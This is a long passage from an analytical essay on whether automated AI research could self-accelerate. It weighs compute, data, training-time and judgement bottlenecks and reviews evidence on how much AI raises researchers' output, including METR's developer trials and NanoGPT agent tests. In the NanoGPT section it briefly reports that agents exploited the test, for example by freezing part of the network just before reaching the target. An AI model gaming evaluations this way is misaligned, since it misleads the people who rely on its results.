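Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method depends on prices. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by only about 40 per cent, so it will spend a larger share of its budget on staff. If σ is 2, it will quadruple its compute per researcher and spend a larger share on compute.

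Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ was 2.58. On this estimate, AI labour could replace chips fairly easily.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to the largest current models instead of raw compute, because researchers may need experiments at that scale. Such experiments have become more expensive because the models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. With this one change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory also runs more experiments.

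Both estimates reflect the same shift in spending from wages to compute. If compute was getting cheaper, the laboratories were replacing labor with compute, as they would if the two were substitutes, but if experiments were getting more expensive, the laboratories were paying more for something they could not do without.

The data cannot show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every laboratory in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. The estimate of −0.10, which is meant to measure how laboratories respond to the price of such experiments, in practice depends only on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be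 badly wrong.

The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also uncertain. One estimate is that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. That implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. The two sources may define research compute differently. An error in the level of the ratio would not affect Whitfill and Wu's result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

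There is some evidence against the estimate of 2.58. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. However, the figures for research compute come directly from the figures for training runs, so this test has the same weakness. The study has only 27 observations, much of its wage data is pieced together from job advertisements and similar sources, and its headcounts mix researchers with other staff. It therefore leaves σ almost as uncertain as it was before.

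### Doing more research with the same chips

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the Forethought report on *r*, replies to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection usually relies on estimates of σ from other industries, which run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these imply that unlimited AI labour could make software progress between 2 and 100 times faster. An estimate of about 0.7 for US manufacturing implies a maximum speed-up of about six times.

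Davidson considers any ceiling below ten implausible, because a laboratory could do far more with unlimited expert labour than a washing-machine factory could. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. This is only a guess by eight people, but it does suggest that the factory estimates are incomplete, because they measure the effect of more workers, while AI labour can also become smarter and faster.

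Davidson also points out that the factory estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Over that range, the formula gives similar results for different values of σ. Doubling labour alone raises output by 33 per cent when σ is 0.5, by 41 per cent when it is 1 and by 46 per cent when it is 2. Estimates from such a narrow range are a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase. This weakens the case for a low ceiling, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is high.

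He and Eth describe several ways to get more research out of a fixed stock of chips. A laboratory could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. It could also use AI researchers to choose experiments better, catch bugs before a run starts, analyse each result in depth and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a doubling of efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of experiments that fit on the chips, neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so the value of σ no longer matters.

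A sceptic can answer that this counts the wrong experiments. If developers use better algorithms to build more capable frontier models, an experiment near the frontier still takes the same share of the chips. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress did not slow. This is his best historical evidence, though it is weakened by the possibility that some of the progress came from the growth in training runs itself rather than from new ideas.

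Davidson thinks σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that the difference matters little in the early stages. In the table above, the two values give similar speed-ups after a tenfold increase in labour, but speed-ups of 10 and 32 after a thousandfold increase. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. When Eth and Davidson allow for a fixed stock of chips, they lower their estimate of *r* from 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2. So even these two advocates of the software explosion think scarce compute could prevent it.

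### Gains that appear only at large scale

Algorithmic progress may depend on growth in training compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Over four years, those rates compound to about 39-fold and 5-fold. A forecaster who assumes the frontier rate would continue on a fixed stock of chips could be far too optimistic.

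Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which

> capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer has more compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a handful of innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software improves and also left out this dependence on scale. Correcting the first error makes an explosion look more likely, while correcting the second makes it look less likely.

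The pattern may also reflect what developers were looking for. They expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to search for algorithms that work well on more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could search for algorithms that suit the machines they had. Eth and Davidson raise the opposite possibility that each increase in scale gave researchers a new set of easy discoveries. In that case, easy discoveries would run out on fixed hardware, and the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than it has in the past.

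Much therefore depends on whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls a key crux of the debate. This also matters for Davidson's case for smaller experiments. Predicting how a known design will perform at a thousand times the size, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, is different from using a small model to discover an idea that helps only in a large one.

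### Training runs that take months

Pretraining a leading model can occupy a large data centre for several months. Unless training gets shorter, each cycle of self-improvement will take at least that long.

Eth and Davidson give an example of how better algorithms could shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and algorithms then become 30 times as efficient, the developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more powerful. Repeating this would cut the following run to about a week. They add that developers choose how long a run lasts and have a strong incentive to shorten it when progress is fast, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date on release. Developers can also improve a system without pretraining it again, by fine-tuning it (a shorter round of further training) or improving the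 software tools around it.

At the rates of algorithmic progress estimated so far, threefold to tenfold a year, a 30-fold gain takes one and a half to three years. So the first big cut in training time comes only after a long wait or after research has already sped up a lot. Training time is therefore more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent it, as Eth and Davidson conclude. The delay could still matter for a forecast that gives a date.

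### Data that nobody has collected

AI systems can produce their own training data when a computer can check the answers. A model can generate many mathematics problems and train on the solutions that pass the check. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours by this kind of practice. Most skills have no such automatic check, and Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports an argument that AI research depends on those skills.

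Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that an automated researcher would have to learn how to design experiments, run very large computing clusters and coordinate dozens of research projects. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt would fail. Reed expects such delays to add up to several years. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI developers, has found that the work depends on scarce experts. McIntyre says "you'll just produce slop" if you scale up too quickly.

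Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than current AI systems do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible, and an AI that found one could move between fields without many new examples. He also expects buying data to help. Developers' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, still far less than the tens of billions they spend on compute.

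The teenager is an imperfect example, because those 20 hours follow about 16 years of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Human learning still shows that the problem has a solution, but not that an AI laboratory will find it within months. Reed thinks an automated researcher would be weakest at inventing a new method of learning. The data bottleneck looks most serious for forecasts in which AI quickly masters every kind of work. Cunningham and colleagues think a laboratory could probably expand its supply of training tasks more easily than it could repeat a one-off gain such as better filtering of web text. They also think AI systems could help design those tasks.

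### Human judgement about what to try

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which of a hundred possible experiments is worth running. If AI lacks taste, a laboratory with a million AI engineers still has to wait for a few people to decide what the engineers should do.

The evidence on taste is mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at decision points in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. They also cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas received high ratings relative to human ones, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI systems attempted research on their own. Judgement about single, well-defined decisions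 seems to be improving quickly, but none of these results shows that AI can set the direction of a research programme for a year.

How much a remaining human task slows research depends on how well other work can substitute for it. Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of the work in a laboratory and all the staff move to the other 10 per cent, where they get ten times as much done. If every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, research can become at most ten times as fast, however quick the AI is. If more AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, the limit is higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Tadepalli took the 0.61 from an existing model of AI and economic growth because nobody has measured the figure for AI research.

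The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests to estimate how fast this happens. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. The ceiling then rises 3.45 times as fast as a self-sustaining acceleration requires. If tasks could not replace one another at all, it would still rise about 1.35 times as fast as required, given Tadepalli's other central inputs.

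In this model, a shortage of AI labour is more likely to stop the acceleration than a shortage of people. As AI takes over more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, so the laboratory also needs algorithms that get more work out of each chip. Tadepalli's central estimate is that algorithms improve at 1.07 times the required rate. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it cannot be used to answer the objection about chips.

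Tadepalli's optimism about human tasks depends on a model in which only length makes a task hard, so AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But choosing a research direction might take an experienced scientist an hour and still be beyond an AI system that can complete week-long software tasks. If so, the time horizon could keep doubling while AI remained unable to do the most important human work.

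### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert expects friction from many small losses rather than one hard limit. He thinks waste and repetition increase as developers add agents and compute. He expects the losses to come from how developers train models, the deep intuitions that training requires and the organisations that carry it out.

Lambert argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already run experiments on their own to lower a model's error on a test, as in a project that Andrej Karpathy released. But lowering a model's error does not always make it more useful to people, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, lies in achieving the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially when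 the developer must avoid making the model worse at something else.

Checking which improvements work together would slow down a large organisation. If ten teams of agents each find a change that improves one benchmark by 2 per cent, somebody still has to find out which of those changes work in the same model. Ten changes make 45 pairs to check, and a hundred changes from a hundred teams make 4,950, before counting larger combinations.

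Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The evidence he quotes is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts depend heavily on law and business practice, so this is weak support for a forecast about AI. His observations from training models are more convincing, but he does not measure the losses. If losses stayed at 30 per cent, progress would be slower but still exponential. Progress would become nearly linear, as he predicts, only if the losses kept growing as the models improved. AI systems may also learn to do some of the work of combining ideas.

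### Growth spurts

When AI improves only one of two parts of training that use equal resources, the growth spurt levels off in the same way as research with too few chips. If each part uses 50 units and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55, a 1.8-fold overall gain. If AI makes that part a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5, a 1.98-fold gain. These gains match the first row of the table above because adding the resources used by two necessary processes is mathematically equivalent to assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

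The feedback loop weakens as the process improves. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the process cuts total cost by about 0.5 per cent. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement cuts total cost by only 0.09 per cent, and after the hundredfold gain by 0.01 per cent. A loop that starts well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore drop below it within a few rounds, even though the AI does its part of the work as well as before.

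A spurt of progress can also end when an algorithm approaches a natural limit. The low-level code that runs on the chips must eventually approach one. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, for example in making trained models run faster, and less with new architectures, where a proper test requires a large training run. METR's agents made early gains on NanoGPT and then stalled, which looks like a small version of a spurt. During a spurt, a forecaster who extrapolated from the improving part would wrongly predict an explosion. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster would want to know what share of the total cost still comes from the parts that AI has not improved.

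### How a bottleneck would show up in a laboratory's records

If AI labour becomes cheap and plentiful while a growing share of a laboratory's budget goes to experimental compute, compute is probably the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending determines how much research effort rises when the company uses more of that input. In the example with equal weights, labour and compute each start with half the budget, so 1 per cent more of either raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. After a tenfold increase in AI labour, labour's share of the budget would fall to 9 per cent if σ is 0.5, stay at 50 per cent if σ is 1 and rise to 76 per cent if σ is 2.

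OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute it uses for coding assistance is not good evidence for the opposite conclusion, because the share would jump in the same way at any value of σ if the company's agents had only just become good enough to use. The test requires several years of data on spending for staff, experiments and AI labour, which the laboratories have not published.

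Managers could also estimate, in a cheap survey suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. Doubling is probably too small a change for estimating σ, because managers would have to distinguish a gain of 33 per cent (if σ is 0.5) from one of 46 per cent (if σ is 2). Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the answers much better, at 1.8 and 4.3 times the progress respectively, though managers would have less experience to base them on.

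Other bottlenecks would produce different evidence. If training time were the limit, the research between training runs would get shorter but the runs would not, so training would take up a growing share of the time between models. If human judgement were the limit, finished experiments would pile up waiting for people to read them, and staff would spend most of their hours choosing experiments and reviewing results. If data were the limit, laboratories would pay experts more for each new gain, and scores would keep rising in mathematics and programming but level off elsewhere. If algorithmic improvements depended on scale, they would keep working in small models but help large ones less and less, unless the laboratory also bought more chips.

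Cunningham and colleagues propose the most direct test, an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour to keep the cost down. If ten times as many agents helped the teams with plenty of chips but did almost nothing for the teams with few, that would show that a shortage of compute was the bottleneck.

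## How much AI raises researchers' output

*Uplift* is the ratio of what a person or team produces with AI help to what they produce without it. The estimate that the feedback loop has a strength of 0.56 depends on an uplift of four, the figure Anthropic's staff gave when polled about their own productivity with Claude. If the true uplift is two, the loop is half as strong.

Estimates of how much AI raises researchers' output rest on five kinds of evidence. The share of code that AI writes is the weakest, because the same share is consistent with almost any increase in output. The volume of code is slightly better, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. In surveys, people estimate the increase itself, but they judge their own speed badly. Controlled trials avoid that error, but so far they have covered ordinary software work instead of AI research. The best evidence comes from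 AI agents working alone on a research problem that people have also worked on, because the results can be compared directly, though this evidence covers only problems with a clear score.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one task a great deal usually speeds up the whole job much less. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, now takes 60 + 4 = 64 hours, so the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

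> overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Here p is the share of time the task took before, and s is how many times faster it has become.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Coding 2× as fast | Coding 10× as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. If the researcher in the example spent ten extra hours checking the AI's code, the project would take 74 hours and the speed-up would fall to 1.35.

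### The share and volume of code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of uplift. Suppose one engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and now writes 20 while Claude writes the other 80. She has saved most of her coding time. A second engineer still writes 100 lines a day and has Claude add 400 more, for charts and tools that nobody much needs. Claude writes 80 per cent of the code in both cases, but the second engineer has gained almost nothing.

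Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of everything they merge. That is a fair reason to trust merged code more than code in general, but it doesn't show that the extra code was worth writing.

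Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of the increase came in 2026. Output per engineer was 2.5 times the 2024 level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude. The fixes were useful, yet worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, or it would have assigned an engineer to make them.

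### What eight times the code implies

Amdahl's law can't explain an eightfold increase in code, because it assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. Anthropic's researchers must either be using far more code per project or writing a lot of code that adds little.

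Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, starts from the first explanation. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that researchers divide their time sensibly. In his simplest model,

> uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.8.

The exponent form assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but the uplift hardly changes if the elasticity is different. If it is 0.5, coding must have become 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, because researchers would have shifted towards other work and would now spend only 17 per cent of their time coding. The uplift would be 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, coding need only have become 4.8 times as fast, because researchers would now spend 83 per cent of their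 time on it, and the uplift would be 2.9.

This stability is partly luck. When the elasticity is near 1, the effect of changing it is proportional to (ln M)² / 2 − ln M, which is zero when M equals e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 is very close to that, which explains the title of Kwa's note, *Because 8 ≈ e²*.

The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The formula gives an uplift of 2.3 if researchers used to spend 40 per cent of their time coding, and exactly 2 if they spent a third.

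Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 when he assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8 gives 4.4, which implies an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

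Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing the majority of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. He also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents alone is 2.5.

A laboratory's progress depends on chips as well as researchers, so an uplift of 2.5 for researchers makes progress less than 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With the same amount of compute, an uplift of 2.5 then makes research as a whole about 1.65 times as fast. If labour is instead weighted by salaries' one-third share of development costs, research is 1.36 times as fast.

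These calculations help to reconcile two statements in the system card, or technical document, that Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain, but judged that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Doubling the pace would take a gain of about 3.5-fold under Greenblatt's rule, or eightfold if labour has a weight of one-third.

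Kwa's estimate also weakens the case that the loop already sustains itself. If researchers became 2.5 times as productive over 16 ECI points, rather than four times, each point raised their output by about 6 per cent. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each point must raise output by 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

### Asking researchers

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower but finds a severalfold gain plausible for much of its technical staff.

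Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that claim would mean. On one straightforward reading, Mythos is as valuable to Anthropic as having all its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour. If that were true, according to the post, powerful AI should be expected far sooner. A respondent who was only recalling how quickly Claude finished some programming tasks may have meant much less.

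METR (2026) tried to separate these meanings by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. To measure *speed*, it asked how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. To measure *value*, it used three questions about how much more useful work people did because they had AI. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

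The speedup from AI can differ from the gain in the value of researchers' output, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Forecasts about research should be based on the gain in value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. She has worked ten times as fast, but if the chart is only slightly useful and she would otherwise have spent the hour reading results, the gain in value could be close to zero.

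Even the lower figures may be too high. METR recruited many respondents by email, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts could be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who know how badly people have judged AI's help before, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

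The trend in the answers may be more informative than their level. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same proportion each year, comparing the years cancels out the exaggeration. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, so it may reflect what they now think of older models as much as how useful those models were.

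### METR's developer trials

METR's best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them is a randomised trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

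The slowdown is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, they thought it took about 80 with AI, but it actually took 119. They overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. Dividing the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff by 1.5 gives about 2.7, close to Kwa's figure. But nobody knows whether people who have used much better tools for a year still overestimate their speed by that much.

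METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

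METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

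Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the effect. For example, if AI cuts one of a developer's tasks from 10 hours to 9 and another from 20 hours to 2, it saves 63 per cent of the time across both. If the developer submits only the first task, the trial shows a saving of 10 per cent.

Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task takes, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

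METR (2026) tried a cheaper method, having a language model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only the tasks that staff chose to give to Claude, so they are better read as an upper limit on how much it sped up their work overall. The transcripts consist almost entirely of the kinds of tasks on which AI helps most, many of which are missing from the second trial.

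### How much research AI leads

Another approach is to measure how much of the research AI does mostly by itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index based on internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

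Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, instead gives the earlier figure as 1 per cent in March. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in about half a year doesn't translate directly into a gain in speed. If the work Claude now leads used to take 26 per cent of researchers' time and now takes none, Amdahl's law implies that research would be 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if Claude mostly led work that nobody would have done before, and larger if it also saved time on work it shared with people. The index measures only who does the work, so it can't distinguish these cases.

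OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, says the company has an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people.

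OpenAI found that in the six months before its report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the *successful* agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The time saved depends on the kind of help the agent needs. A researcher who answers two questions in 15 minutes while the agent does the rest of a six-hour task saves nearly six hours, but she saves almost nothing if she has to watch it all afternoon to catch mistakes. OpenAI also found that agents produced very little text for high-level planning, and it says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

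OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents useful, judging by how much they use them. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage each used more than $7,000. For comparison, METR values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. But OpenAI's researchers don't pay for the AI themselves, so their usage is weaker evidence of the agents' value than a customer's would be.

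Success rates also depend on how success is judged. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, but another copy of Claude judged the results. Automatic tests can be lenient too. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems.

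In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Mythos Preview scored 64 per cent against human researchers at 129 moments, which Anthropic had picked because the researcher then took a detour. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The first result shows that Claude could often have saved a researcher from a mistake, but not that it chooses better than researchers in general.

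### Agents and people on the same problem

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is therefore more useful than the factor of 52. Frontier laboratories have already spent years improving their own training code, so a similar agent would improve it far less.

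METR (2026) used NanoGPT to test AI agents on a problem where the easy gains were gone. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train the model fastest, cut the training time on eight specified chips from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records. METR started its agents from the 78th record, which was about 86 seconds.

METR's figure of $2,500 in human labour for each 1 per cent improvement comes from interviews with two of the most successful contributors and from an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work, which METR priced at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. The estimate leaves out the cost of computing, but the two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records.

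METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each over five days to cover their running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, and their apparent gains were random variation in training time. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. METR's estimate of human costs implies that spending $10,000 on human researchers would have made it about 4 per cent faster.

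METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget beyond which an extra dollar is better spent on a person than on an agent. It was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Up to those amounts, the agent produced at least as much improvement as a person would have for the same money.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for GPT-5.5 | Horizon for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
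| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work, which is very uncertain. METR thinks its figure may be too low, because it leaves out casual conversations and the earlier research that contributors drew on. A higher figure would make the agents look better. The agents also spent more than they needed to, because 70 to 90 per cent of their spending went on experiments, which METR thinks they ran inefficiently. But METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the largest speed-up the agents could find.

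The models' ideas were also less useful than they looked. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from the two best models, but those ideas accounted for only half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less helpful for other models. Some changes exploited the test, for example by freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. People had used the same speedrun to invent Muon, a training method that developers have since adopted widely.

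This comparison is the most direct, because it counts both results and costs, and the least favourable to AI. But the agents started from code that already included some improvements by AI, which left them fewer easy gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all newer than the models it did test. It also notes that METR didn't test people working with AI, which is how most research happens. An agent that runs out of ideas after $3,000 could still be very useful to someone who can give it new ideas.

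### What a better trial would measure

The evidence suggests that by mid-2026 AI had multiplied the output of individual researchers at a leading laboratory by perhaps 2 to 3, and had sped up the laboratory's overall progress by less. The upper half of that range assumes that each line of Anthropic's code is nearly as valuable as it was before. A better estimate needs an experiment inside a laboratory that has the most capable models and enough chips. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that public evidence currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

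Whitfill and Cunningham propose a trial that gives some teams a new model and others its predecessor. This should avoid many of the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial, because developers would probably accept the older model more readily than working without AI. The two models should be several ECI points apart, which would make the results much easier to distinguish than the effects of a single point. Over five points, research output would have to roughly double to meet the threshold of 15 per cent per point, whereas at 9 per cent per point it would rise by about half.

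The laboratory would have to choose whole teams at random, give them equal computing power and count research results instead of code. For a team working on training methods, the result could be how much less computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score. Researchers who don't know which AI the team used would check whether the improvement is real and holds in a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies also publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. This would be more informative than the share of code, though it wouldn't show how many of those advances people would have found without AI.

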